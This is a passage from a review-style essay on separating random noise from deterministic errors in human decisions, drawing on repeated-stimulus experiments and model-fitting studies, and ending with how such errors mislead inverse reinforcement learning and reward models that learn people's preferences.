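This orientation bias cannot easily explain why mirroring reduced agreement in the two-deck game. Mirroring around 45° turns a nearly vertical card into a nearly horizontal one, so equal extra weight on both would affect a sequence and its mirror image in the same way. A constant error in perceived tilt would affect them differently, because a player who adds 5° to every tilt would judge the evidence to be 0.50 from a card at 10° and 0.17 from its mirror image at 80°, when the correct value is 0.34 for both. The fitted model also allowed for this kind of error.

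Together, the biases in timing and orientation accounted for 72% of the deterministic part with two decks and 46% with three. People's slight preference for the deck that had been correct on the previous trial added another 7% and 1%. The rest is unexplained, but it might come from people adjusting to the range of recent tilts or comparing each card with the ones before it.

### Repeated games with slot machines

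Randomness is harder to interpret when people have a reason to vary their choices. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tested whether exploration is really random. Students played an average of about 154 short games, each with two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. In each game, one machine had a higher average payout, but students had to find out which.

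The computer dictated the first four plays of each game, and the student then had either one free choice or six. With six choices left, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile because the student has time to use what they learn. About 65 pairs of games, played several minutes apart, had exactly the same four opening plays and payouts. Wang and Wilson compared the first free choice in the two games of each pair. They tested 80 students but left out 15 who hadn't reliably found the better machine by the end of the six-choice games.

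If choices are purely random apart from the difference in average payouts, agreement is easy to predict. Let p be the probability that a student chooses the machine with the lower average so far. She chooses it in both games with probability p² and avoids it in both with probability (1 − p)². Therefore

inconsistent choices = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, she should give different answers in 42% of the pairs. If every departure from the higher average were a fixed response to the payouts she saw, she would never give different answers.

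The value of p depends on how different the machines look, so the calculation must treat easy and hard games separately. Suppose that p is 0.1 in half of the games and 0.5 in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but random choice would produce 18% inconsistency in the easy games and 50% in the hard ones, or 34% overall. An experimenter who used only the average would expect 42% and would mistake the 8-point gap for evidence of a deterministic influence. Wang and Wilson avoided this by calculating the prediction separately for each difference in payouts and each pattern of opening plays.

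The students' inconsistency fell between zero and the random prediction in both short and long games. To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson fitted a model in which the choice depends on

difference in average payouts + bonus for the less familiar machine + preference for one side + repeated noise + new noise

The repeated noise has the same value in both games of a pair. It could represent, for example, a student's tendency to pay most attention to the latest payout, which the rest of the model can't capture because it uses only averages. The repeated noise made up 14% of the noise variance, and the new noise made up the other 86%.

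Wang and Wilson describe the 14% as a lower bound on the deterministic share, but it is an estimate, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. When they ran the analysis on simulated students, it underestimated the standard deviation of the repeated noise by about 32% and got that of the new noise almost exactly right, which suggests that the 14% is too low. If the same error applies to the real data, the deterministic share would be roughly 26%.

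Even the corrected figure isn't directly comparable with the one third found in the card game. The card analysis measured departures from an ideal observer, while the slot-machine analysis measured departures from a simple model of each student's habits. A student who always prefers the left-hand machine is acting suboptimally, but the model includes a term for her preference, so it doesn't count as noise.

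Both kinds of noise were larger in long games, and they grew by a similar factor. One would expect this if the students simply gave less weight to payouts when they had more choices ahead of them. Halving the effect of the payouts leads to the same choices as leaving it unchanged and doubling every other term, including both kinds of noise. A student may therefore explore more without her brain generating extra randomness.

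### What ends up in the random share

Both experiments divide variability into a part that repeats with the stimulus and a part that doesn't. The second part can include deterministic processes that depend on something other than the stimulus, such as where people look, whether they fidget, and what they remember from earlier games, which are Wang and Wilson's examples. They conclude that all of the remaining 86% could in principle be deterministic.

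Slow drift is a concern in the card game because a player who gradually gives less weight to early cards may answer the same sequence differently ten minutes later, although he follows a definite rule each time. Drugowitsch and colleagues looked for such changes in several ways. Accuracy, the size of the fitted noise, and the biases in timing and orientation were similar in the first and second halves of the experiment. The biases also didn't differ significantly after correct and incorrect answers. Answers to repeated sequences agreed about as often within the first half as within the second.

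Their most direct test compared repeats that came soon after each other with repeats further apart. If the rule drifted, responses to close repeats should be more consistent, because the rule would have had less time to change. But agreement didn't depend on how far apart the two showings were, and the estimated deterministic share was similar for close and distant pairs.

These controls make slow drift an unlikely explanation for most of the random share, but they are less informative about fast changes. Even the close pairs were usually several minutes apart, so a rule that changed completely from one minute to the next would make close and distant pairs equally inconsistent. For the rats that kept relearning a fixed rule, for example, a double-pass analysis would count most of the relearning errors as random. In the card game, the previous trial's correct deck had only a small influence,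 but that finding concerns a simple preference for one deck. People could also have changed how they weighted particular tilts.

Responses also depend on the state of the brain when the stimulus arrives. In *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026) recorded brain activity while six people looked for faint striped patches among specks, with 6,020 trials per person. People were more sensitive to the patches when the display appeared at a certain point in the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical brain activity that repeats about ten times per second. They also gave the same answer to both showings of a display more often when both fell in the better half of the wave than when at least one did not.

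The difference in agreement was only one or two percentage points, so the alpha rhythm explains little of the inconsistency. Still, some variation that looks random relative to the stimulus follows a measurable brain state. Pilipenko and colleagues interpret the result as lower internal noise in the better half of the wave, because people detected more patches in that half and reported fewer that weren't there.

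They also found that people's filters for the patch were more sharply tuned in the better half, which may also help explain the lower agreement. If one showing falls in the better half and the other in the worse half, two different filters process the same specks and may give different answers. Some of the inconsistency could then come from a predictable change in the filter, without additional noise.

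Repeating a question can also make people look more consistent than they are, because they may recognize it and give their earlier answer from memory (Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*). This is unlikely with long sequences of tilted patterns, but it is a serious problem with questions in words. Kolvoort and colleagues asked people how likely one event was given others that caused it or resulted from it, and they disguised the repeats. They set the same logical problem in different subjects, such as economics and the weather, swapped equivalent events, and asked sometimes for the probability that an event was present and sometimes for the probability that it was absent. These changes produced 20 versions of each problem.

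A person's two answers to the same problem differed by 11 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the information given. This variability was highest in the first block of questions and then stayed level. If people had recognized the problems and settled on fixed answers, the variability should have kept falling.

Disguising a repeated question also changes the input. Someone might have personal reasons for answering differently about economies and storms, so her answers would vary for reasons other than chance. Kolvoort and colleagues found no effect of the topic on average answers or on their variability, but such individual differences could cancel out in the averages. Disguised repeats therefore risk counting a reaction to the wording as noise, though with exact repeats people may seem consistent only because they remember their earlier answers.

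Persistent noise can also inflate agreement. The formula for agreement assumes the random errors on the two showings are independent, but Sanborn and colleagues report that errors in people's judgments can remain correlated over long periods. If an error persists until the stimulus returns, it will look like a deterministic deviation. Close repeats should then agree more often than distant ones, so the card game's test for drift is also evidence against this problem, at least for errors that fade over a few minutes.

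### Noise that a wrong model amplifies

The double-pass method has a more basic limitation in distinguishing noise from wrong inference. The observer with the filter for the wrong stripes misreported 18% of the patches. If he saw each patch twice, his two answers would differ on 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 30%, of the patches. Purely random choice predicts exactly this inconsistency, so the method would attribute all of his errors to noise, although the right filter would prevent nearly all of them.

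A large random share therefore shows that people's errors are not purely deterministic, but a wrong model could still be turning a little noise into a lot of variability. The card game results are compatible with either a very noisy inference process or a less noisy one that uses its signals badly.

A rough calculation can test one version of this second possibility. The player described earlier ignores how far each card tilts and counts the cards on each side. Small errors in perceived tilt can change his count by putting a card near the boundary on the wrong side. With the sensory error of about 2.5° found in the second card experiment, this happens to about one card in fifty. Relative to the strength of the evidence, the same sensory error produces about ten times as much random variance under his rule as in an ideal observer.

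Even so, counting cannot explain what people did. People's random errors had about twice the variance of their fixed errors, but the counting rule would produce roughly the opposite ratio and far too little random variance in total. Another rule might amplify sensory noise more and leave fewer fixed errors, but it would have to amplify very small sensory errors enormously while staying close to the right answer on average.

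Amplification is easier to defend if the original noise arises during the inference, for example in the brain's representation of each card's evidence. The last-card trials measured perceptual noise separately, but no one has done the same for inference noise in the card game. Repeating the cards measures how much randomness there is in the final choice, but not how much there was before the player's rule acted on it.

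## Whether better models of behavior shrink the apparent noise

Few experiments repeat their stimuli exactly. Researchers more often fit a model to people's choices and attribute whatever it doesn't predict to a noise parameter, so the estimated noise depends on the model as well as the person.

Suppose a man answers "right" whenever x + c + r is above zero, where x is the evidence on the screen, c is a habit that depends on his last few answers, and r appears random. If c and r are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, a model that includes only x will estimate noise of 1.41. Adding c to the model lowers the estimate to 1. But r may contain another habit that nobody has thought of, so the fitted noise is only an upper bound on his randomness under the conditions the experimenter recorded.

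A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in one data set and make behavior look less random than it is, so researchers test the model on choices they did not use to fit it.

If much of the apparent noise in behavior comes from suboptimal inference, better models should reduce it. Researchers have tried to build such models by identifying the wrong assumption behind the inference and by training flexible programs to predict choices without any theory.

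### Poor inference that passes for poor eyesight

In the main experiment by Stengård and van den Berg, people saw four ellipses and reported whether one of them was a target. Targets leaned clockwise by an angle μ and the other ellipses leaned counterclockwise by the same angle. In some conditions, the experimenters also scattered the tilts around these values with a standard deviation s. The odds that a single ellipse is a target, given its registered tilt x, are

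odds = exp(2μx / (σ² + s²))

With μ = 5° and no scatter, this is the formula from the two-tilt example. The ideal observer averages the odds of the four ellipses and reports a target if the average is above one. For example, odds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 average 0.9, so the best answer is "absent", even though one ellipse looks more like a target than not.

On average, people's sensitivity, d′, was 18.1% below the best possible value. Sensitivity is the distance between the average signals for the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the two-tilt task, raising the participant's σ from 5.5° to 6.7° would produce the same loss. A researcher who fits σ freely could therefore conclude that the participant sees slightly worse but infers perfectly. Fitting the rate of attention lapses freely can hide poor decisions in the same way.

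Stengård and van den Berg limited this flexibility by placing prior distributions on the model's parameters. In some conditions, they also left the ellipses on the screen until people answered, which should have made sensory noise negligible. They found no evidence that the shortfall depended on the amount of sensory noise or on the scatter of the tilts.

The model that explained the choices best follows the ideal rule but adds an error to the final log odds. It clearly outperformed the same model without this error and ten models of simpler strategies, such as responding to the most clockwise ellipse. The error term covers incomplete knowledge of the task and poor weighting of the ellipses as well as noisy computation. The study therefore attributed the unexplained part of behavior to inference rather than to vision, but did not determine how much of it was random.

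### A wrong belief and noise together

Acerbi and colleagues tried to break down this unexplained part. Their 24 participants saw a line of 100 dots, one of which was the target, and a separate cue that showed roughly where the target was. They moved a cursor to their best guess. The dots displayed the prior directly, clustering where the target was more likely to be, so participants didn't have to learn or remember it. The arrangement of the dots changed on every trial. The cue was less reliable when it appeared further from the line.

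The researchers built 24 observer models by combining three decision rules with three optional flaws: noise in seeing the cue, noise in judging the distribution of the dots, and occasional lapses. Every model could also hold a wrong belief about how reliable the cue was. The winning model had this wrong belief, noise in judging the distribution, lapses on about 3% of trials, and a variable decision:

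P(choosing a position) ∝ (posterior belief in that position)^κ

At κ = 1, a person draws one random sample from their belief, and when κ is large, they almost always make the best guess. For most participants, κ was between 1.8 and 14, with a median of 6.4. In a choice between two options, someone who is 66% sure which one is better would choose it 66% of the time at κ = 1 and 99% of the time at κ = 6.4.

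Acerbi and colleagues found that allowing for a mistaken belief about the cue's reliability greatly improved their model, but noise in the decision was still necessary. They compared models using a score on which a difference of 10 points already counts as strong evidence. Requiring the winning model to use the cue's true reliability worsened its score by 178 points. Removing variability from the decision worsened the score by 173 points, averaged across models.

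Describing decisions as variable still does not identify the mechanism. People might represent the posterior noisily, draw a few samples from it, or choose at random between good options. Changes in strategy from trial to trial would also look like noise in a model that assumes a fixed strategy. Acerbi and colleagues looked for such changes and found no strong effect, though they could not rule out every kind.

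Their results also qualify the idea that complexity makes inference worse. Relative to the best possible performance, people did about as well with two-peaked distributions as with bell curves. In earlier experiments, people who had to learn a two-peaked distribution from experience sometimes needed thousands of trials. They probably struggled mostly with learning the internal model, and less with computing with it.

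### People who overlook their own noise

People can also misjudge the noise in their own thinking. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, showed people a ring of eight striped patches and asked whether the average tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise from horizontal. They made the task harder by lowering the contrast, which made each patch harder to see, and by widening the spread of tilts, which made the patches harder to combine. Each change reduced accuracy by about 12%.

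On half of the trials, a cue indicated the correct answer with 75% reliability. People should rely on the cue more when their own judgment is worse. They did so when the patches were faint, but when the tilts were widely spread, they used the cue even less than in the easy condition. They were also more confident with spread-out tilts than with faint patches, although they were equally accurate with both. In another experiment, participants could skip the judgment and have it marked correct 75% of the time, and they took this option less often when the tilts were spread out. Herce Castañón and colleagues conclude that people adapt to noise in seeing but are unaware of noise that arises when they combine what they see.

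A simplified version with averages of 5° to either side shows why blindness would reduce the use of the cue. When the cue favors "clockwise" by three to one, the ideal observer should move the cutoff between the two answers by

shift = σ² × ln(3) / 10

The optimal shift in the cutoff is 1.0° when the total noise is 3° and 2.7° when it is 5°. An observer who doesn't notice that the noise has grown will still move the cutoff by 1.0°. The researchers measured cue use in units of the noise, so the same shift drops from 0.33 to 0.20, and the observer appears to trust the cue less even though his belief about it hasn't changed.

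Herce Castañón and colleagues estimated each person's noise from trials without a useful cue. With no further free parameters, a model in which people don't account for the noise of combining patches reproduced their overconfident behavior. This is strong evidence that people hold a specific wrong belief about their noise, but the belief causes few of their errors. In the example with 5° of noise, replacing the unadjusted cutoff with the correct one reduces errors on cued trials only from 13.9% to 12.7%.

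Some of what the study calls integration noise may not be random either. Suppose someone always ignores the same four of the eight patches. If the tilts have a standard deviation of 10°, the errors in their estimate of the average will have a standard deviation of about 3.5°. Showing the same ring twice would reveal that these errors aren't random, because they would repeat.

### Believing that a stable world is changing

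Including a person's wrong belief in a model removes more apparent noise if that belief makes their predictions fluctuate. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, people guessed which of two rods lightning would strike next. The probability stayed fixed within each block, and people watched 200 strikes before making 200 predictions. The best strategy was to choose the rod that lightning struck more often every time. People chose that rod only some of the time, and at every probability they were more likely to predict a rod if it had just been struck.

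Suppose that lightning strikes the left rod 70% of the time and a woman updates her estimate after each strike by the rule

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest outcome

where the outcome is 1 for left and 0 for right. Her estimate keeps moving around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If she always picks the rod that she thinks is likelier, she will choose the wrong one on about one trial in ten. A model that assumes she has learned the true probability must treat these choices as noise, whereas a model that contains her rule and the sequence of strikes predicts all of them.

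Her rule fits both a false belief in change and a correct belief that takes effort to keep precise, so a smaller residual doesn't favor either explanation.

Finer patterns in behavior can better distinguish between explanations. People were also less likely to predict a strike if one had occurred further back. Of the study's two penalties, one on precise beliefs and one on representing unpredictable environments, only the first reproduced this effect. The model with that penalty also assumes that people track how often one outcome follows another. An observer who tracked these transitions but wrongly believed that their frequencies changed might behave similarly, so the result is clearer evidence against the penalty on representing unpredictable environments than against the false belief.

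### What a neural network can find

Researchers can also skip the search for a named assumption and train a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, to predict choices. It can capture patterns that nobody has described. A common score for its predictions is the average surprise, also called the negative log-likelihood:

average surprise = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual choice)

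A model that gives both options 50% scores 0.69. If a person chooses an option with probability q and the model predicts p, the expected surprise has two parts:

expected surprise = [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first bracket is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor with the same inputs. The second is the extra loss from inaccurate predictions, and it is never negative. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.6, the brackets are 0.50 and 0.09. Better training can remove only the 0.09. Adding inputs can also reduce the 0.50, because q depends on which information about the trial the model receives.

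*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the slot-machine task that Wang and Wilson had adapted for their repeated games. The researchers combined earlier studies into a data set of 1,392 people and 169,376 games. The simple model for this task has the same terms as Wang and Wilson's, but only one kind of noise. The researchers compared it with seven kinds of network, which they trained on 80% of the games and tested on a separate 10%.

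They expressed the improvement as a pseudo-R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's surprise to that of a constant guess. The simple model reached 0.217, and the networks reached between 0.312 and 0.385. For the best network, the typical probability of the choice that a person actually made rose from 58% to 65%. (This is a geometric mean, calculated from the average surprise.)

Even perfect predictions give a pseudo-R² of only 0.28 for the person with q = 0.8, so a pseudo-R² of 0.385 does not mean that the other 61.5% of behavior is random. The improvement shows that the simple model's noise parameter had absorbed some predictable behavior, but not what share of the noise was predictable.

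The networks' accuracy suggests where the gain came from. The table gives the percentage of first free choices that each type of model predicted correctly in short games (one free choice) and long games (six). The network figures are averages across network types.

| Data and inputs | Simple model, short games | Simple model, long games | Networks, short games | Networks, long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
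| Everyone pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Individuals distinguished | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| First game of each person | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |

When the networks weren't given the players' identities, they were hardly more accurate than the simple model. They gained about two percentage points when they could learn individual habits. This suggests that the simple formula already captures most of what can be predicted from the payouts about the average person's choice. Results from repeated games also support this, since Wang and Wilson attributed only 14% of the noise variance to fixed responses to the payouts. A network with only two memory units achieved more than half of the best network's gain in pseudo-R².

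Some of the gain may also arise because the simple model's parameters were estimated for each person from only about a hundred games, while the networks could learn from everyone at once. Imprecise estimates can make predictions overconfident, and the surprise score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

### The gap that the networks did not close

People's choices are less predictable in long games than in short ones, and researchers usually call the difference random exploration. If the simple model had missed a complicated strategy for long games, the networks should have narrowed this gap in predictability. But the gap was 8.0 points in the pooled analysis and 6.0 when the analysis distinguished individuals, about the same as for the simple model. Luo and colleagues conclude that the simple model's limited flexibility cannot fully explain the extra variability.

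This is good evidence against a hidden strategy that depends only on the recorded inputs, but weaker evidence that the variability is random. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record where people looked, how they fidgeted, or how alert or bored they were. As in Wang and Wilson's experiment, people may also just give less weight to payouts in long games.

Some of Luo and colleagues' additional tests are less informative than they seem. In the analysis of first games, the gap was smaller for the networks than for the simple model, which they took as a sign that the networks had recovered some structure in long games. But the table shows that the networks predicted both kinds of game worse. The networks had only about 1,100 games for training and 140 for testing, so the smaller gap looks more like the result of too little data.

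In another analysis, the networks could carry information from one game to the next, and the gap was still 5.4 points. However, they received only the four plays that the computer had dictated in each earlier game, not the person's own free choices or the resulting rewards. A habit such as changing sides after a disappointing free choice would therefore still look like noise.

Predictions also improved over the course of long games, as expected if people explore less when they have fewer choices left. But the last choice was still harder to predict than the single choice in a short game, even though exploring could not inform any later choice in either case. In this test, the network used its own predictions of the earlier free choices instead of the actual ones, so missing information could explain at least part of the difference.

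More data would help distinguish these possibilities. If predictions keep improving as the training set grows, the current residual overestimates the noise. If they level off, the network probably already extracts all the predictive information in its inputs, but adding an input such as eye position could still lower the residual.

### Noise ceilings and how to exceed them

People answer repeated stimuli inconsistently, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling, and it applies to average surprise as well as accuracy. If someone gives her usual answer to each display 80% of the time, no model given only the display can have an average surprise below 0.50. A network that scores 0.51 has little room to improve, while one that scores 0.60 fails to capture some of the display's effect on her answers.

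A model whose input includes more than the display can exceed this ceiling. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, Centaur, on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. For each prediction, Centaur's input includes what the same person did earlier in the experiment. It predicted the choices of people not in its training data better than specialized cognitive models did in all but one experiment, with an average surprise of 0.44 compared with 0.56.

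Suppose a man judging balanced displays alternates between spells of answering "left" and spells of answering "right", each lasting 20 trials. If repeats of a display are far apart and fall in unrelated spells, he agrees with himself half of the time, which puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy at 50%. A program that ignores the display and always predicts his previous answer is wrong only when a new spell begins, so it is right 95% of the time, well above the ceiling.

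In this case, the ceiling was correct for predictors that see only the display. The program does better because his answers are not independent. This makes his variability predictable, but it may still arise randomly, for example if chance fluctuations in his brain start each new spell. Earlier choices can also reveal stable traits, such as a person's liking for unfamiliar options. Beating a ceiling that comes from repeats therefore does not prove that the person follows a deterministic rule.

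Binz and colleagues also ran simulations in which they fed Centaur its own earlier responses instead of a person's real choices. In the slot-machine games, it earned about as much as people did and favored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. The researchers consider such simulations a much stronger test than predicting the next choice, because the model cannot copy a person's recent behavior.

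A comparison with Centaur shows how much the residual depends on the model. In a game with three options, a cognitive model carried over from other tasks had an average surprise of 0.98, not far below the 1.10 of pure guessing. Centaur scored 0.42 on the same choices. A researcher with only the cognitive model might have described these people as choosing almost at random.

### Good predictions without a known cause

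Even a model that predicts well may not reveal whether a person holds a wrong belief or uses a shortcut. In *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, 198 people saw samples of 2, 5 or 10 balls and decided which of two jars each sample came from. In the hardest version, balls of a rare color made up 20% of one jar and 10% of the other. If the rare color is red and the common one blue, a red ball should count as much as 5.9 blue balls. One red ball therefore favors the jar with more red in a sample of two or five, but a sample of ten must contain at least two.

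A person might simply choose the jar with more red whenever she sees a red ball. Her choices would differ from the ideal observer's only when a sample of ten contains exactly one red ball. Another person might reason correctly but believe that a red ball counts as much as ten blue ones. He would make the same choices as she does on every possible sample in this experiment, so a network trained on either person's choices would predict the other's equally well.

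Noise can help distinguish these strategies. Someone who weighs each ball imprecisely should waver most when red and blue nearly balance. Someone who follows the red-ball shortcut but occasionally slips should have the same error rate for any sample with a red ball. By comparing such models, the study found that Bayesian models, most with wrong settings, best described 55% of people in the hardest version and 86% in an easier one with unequal jars. Shortcuts best described the rest. The evidence was strong for 87% of the people classed as following the red-ball shortcut, but for only about a third of those classed as assigning their own weights to the balls.

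A different experiment may separate explanations that a better fit cannot. Sensory noise and coarse computation are confounded in ordinary two-choice data, but Shivkumar and colleagues estimated them separately by analyzing a task in which people judged the position of sounds while seeing lights that gave no clue to the answer. Longer stimuli reduced the sensory noise and made the computation more precise.

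In the jar example, larger samples would be enough to distinguish the two people. If a sample of 20 balls includes a single red one, the person who overvalues red balls should now choose the jar with less red, because the 19 blue balls outweigh the red one, while the person with the shortcut should still choose the jar with more red.

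## What preference learners get wrong when they treat every error as noise

This problem is harder for a preference learner. The researchers who designed the jar experiment knew the correct answers, but a preference learner has to infer what a person wants from choices that include mistakes. Most learners handle this by assuming that the mistakes are random.

### What the noise term assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function, a numerical description of their goals, from their actions. A popular version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies the Boltzmann choice rule to whole sequences of actions. It then picks the reward function that makes the person's actions most likely (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*).

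Developers of language models use a similar rule. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r. The training usually assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Under this formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores one point more than its rival should win 73% of comparisons.

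Both rules follow from adding a random error to each option's value and having the person choose the option with the higher total, provided the errors are independent and have a particular, slightly skewed distribution. This assumes that the person makes a new error on every choice and that the errors are unrelated to the features in the reward function. Someone who overrates the same kind of option every time violates both assumptions.

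This error has two traditional interpretations. The psychologist Louis Thurstone attributed it to the chooser, whose impression of each option fluctuates from moment to moment. The economists Daniel McFadden and Charles Manski emphasized the analyst's ignorance. In their view, a person may know exactly what she wants but have reasons that the analyst didn't record.

Treating variable choices as noise or as the effect of an unrecorded factor can lead to the same formula but different advice. Suppose a woman takes the faster of two roads on 80% of days. If she takes the slower road by mistake because her impressions fluctuate, a navigation app should always send her the fast way. If she takes it because she has a passenger on those days who gets carsick on the fast road, that advice would be wrong one day in five. A third possibility is that the unrecorded factor is a recurring mistake.

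### Two commuters

Suppose a commuter cares only about time. The motorway takes 30 minutes and a scenic road takes 36, whatever the weather, but he wrongly believes that rain slows the motorway to 40 minutes. It rains on half the days, so he takes each road half the time.

A preference learner knows the true times but not his belief. It assumes that

P(motorway) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6w))

where w is the weight he puts on a minute. A 50% share gives w = 0, so the learner concludes that he doesn't care about time. More data makes the learner surer of this. After 100 days, its 95% interval for w runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, and after 1,000 days from −0.02 to 0.02.

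Allowing for a taste for scenery doesn't help. If s is the value of the scenery, 6w in the formula becomes 6w − s, and a 50% share requires s = 6w. The learner can no longer determine w, but it infers that the scenery is worth exactly 6 minutes to him if he cares about time at all. An app using this estimate would send him to the dentist by a pretty road that takes 4 minutes longer, and he would gain nothing from it.

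A second commuter knows the true times but errs at random, and he takes the motorway on 80% of days. The learner's estimate is now w = ln(4)/6, or about 0.23 per minute, and the interval around it narrows from 0.15–0.31 after 100 days to 0.21–0.26 after 1,000. This estimate is the product of how much he cares about travel time and how carefully he chooses, because his choices depend only on that product. But the learner correctly infers that he prefers the faster road, and more data improves the estimate.

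Telling each commuter the true travel times separates the two cases. The table shows how often these commuters and two others, who have real reasons to avoid the motorway, take it.

| Commuter | Dry days | Rainy days | All days | All days, after learning the true times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that rain slows the motorway | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Errs at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
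| Values the scenery at 6 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hates driving on motorways in the rain | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Recording the weather doesn't distinguish the man with the false belief from the man who hates motorways in the rain. One test is to tell both men the true travel times, since only the first would then change his behavior. But this requires someone to intervene, and it works only if people believe what they are told. A learner that can only observe choices has to estimate beliefs from them.

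### When mistakes average out

Some deterministic mistakes behave like noise. Suppose a man is willing to pay £1 in tolls for every three minutes saved, and on each of several hundred trips he misjudges the time saved by an amount fixed for that trip. If his misjudgments are unrelated to the true times and the tolls, they weaken the apparent effects of time and money on his choices by the same factor. The learner will underestimate how reliably he chooses, but it will still correctly estimate that he trades £1 for three minutes.

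Mistakes don't average out if they correlate with a feature in the reward function. Suppose the learner has data on many of the first commuter's trips, where the motorway's true advantage varies evenly from −10 to 20 minutes. On dry days he takes the motorway whenever it is faster, and on rainy days only when it is at least 10 minutes faster. In the combined data, he switches to the motorway gradually, with the switch centered on 5 minutes, so the learner estimates that the scenery is worth 5 minutes to him. This is the average of his mistakes, which are zero on dry days and 10 minutes on rainy ones.

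To average out misjudgments, a preference learner also needs data from different trips. A thousand choices between the same two roads contain a thousand independent random errors but only one fixed misjudgment. With enough repeated choices, the fixed part makes up most of the error left after averaging, even if most of the original variability was random. If a third of the error variance were fixed, as in the card game, the fixed part would make up 83% of the remaining error variance after averaging ten choices between the same options, and 98% after averaging a hundred.

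Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make a similar point with the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the reward function is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's deviation as an independent error.

One proposal is to apply the Boltzmann rule to policies rather than individual choices, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do in each situation. Better policies are more likely, but a person who has picked a poor one sticks to it. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of picking route A. The usual model treats each day's choice as independent, so the probability that she picks it on all four of four days is one in 10,000, and a learner that was unsure about the reward would take this as strong evidence that she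 likes something about the route. If she picked a policy once and followed it, the probability is still 10%, so the four days together are only as informative as one.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The new model adapted to each player in less than three minutes of play and predicted almost as well as a program trained on other people's games. Players often repeated the same suboptimal action when they returned to the same situation.

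The reward was known in these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan expect a model that predicts people better to infer their rewards better too, but they left this to future work. The new model also doesn't explain why someone repeats an action. It would learn that the first commuter avoids the motorway in the rain, but not the belief behind it.

### What a wrong model of people can still recover

A learner may not need accurate predictions to find out what someone wants. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner using the Boltzmann model will identify the right optimal behavior as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact pattern of errors. The theorem assumes that the learner has unlimited data and that the person takes every action at least occasionally. A learner that assumes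 people are perfectly optimal has no such guarantee when people make errors.

If it rained on only 30% of days, the first commuter would take the motorway on the other 70%. A learner that ignored the weather would correctly infer that the motorway is his best route, although it would underestimate how much he cares about time. A learner that recorded the weather would treat rainy days as a separate situation. Because he never takes the motorway on those days, it would recommend the scenic road whenever it rained, even though the motorway is still better. More detailed records, which improved predictions in the previous section, can therefore make inferences about values worse.

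A system that has to choose between imperfect options needs to know how the person would rank them all, not just which behavior is best. Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann model can still recover this ranking when its value of β is wrong, but not when it contains any other error.

They also proved that none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about the transition function, which gives the probability of each outcome after each action. A learner makes this mistake if it assumes that a person knows these probabilities when his beliefs about them are false. For example, suppose a man believes that an action is equally likely to lead to outcome X or Y. The action is worth the same to him whether X is worth ten points and Y none, or each is worth five, so his behavior can't reveal which reward function he has. If X actually happens 90% of the time, the action is worth 9 points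 under the first reward function and 5 under the second.

In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct transition function would lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. They examined this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 when both rank all policies the same way. They proved that a learner with any error in the transition function, however small, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of an error in the discount rate, which describes how much less people value later rewards.

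These worst-case results show that the inference goes badly wrong for at least one reward function. They don't show how often this happens with the preferences people actually have. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions may remove the bad cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

Another of their theorems concerns small errors in observed behavior. A woman who values tea 0.01 points more than coffee should choose tea 50.25% of the time when β is 1, and one with the opposite preference should choose it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in measuring their choices can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. The distance measure treats this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong the preferences are, even though either woman would lose only 0.01 points if her preference were mistaken.

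### How much better models help

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also proved that a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses an odd case in which the learner sees a single action, and the person has a quirk that would make exactly that action far more likely, but only if his preferences were at one extreme. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that happen to match the data so precisely.

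Hong and colleagues then ruled out such cases with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as the value of some goal rises, it must not become more likely again as the value rises further. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error

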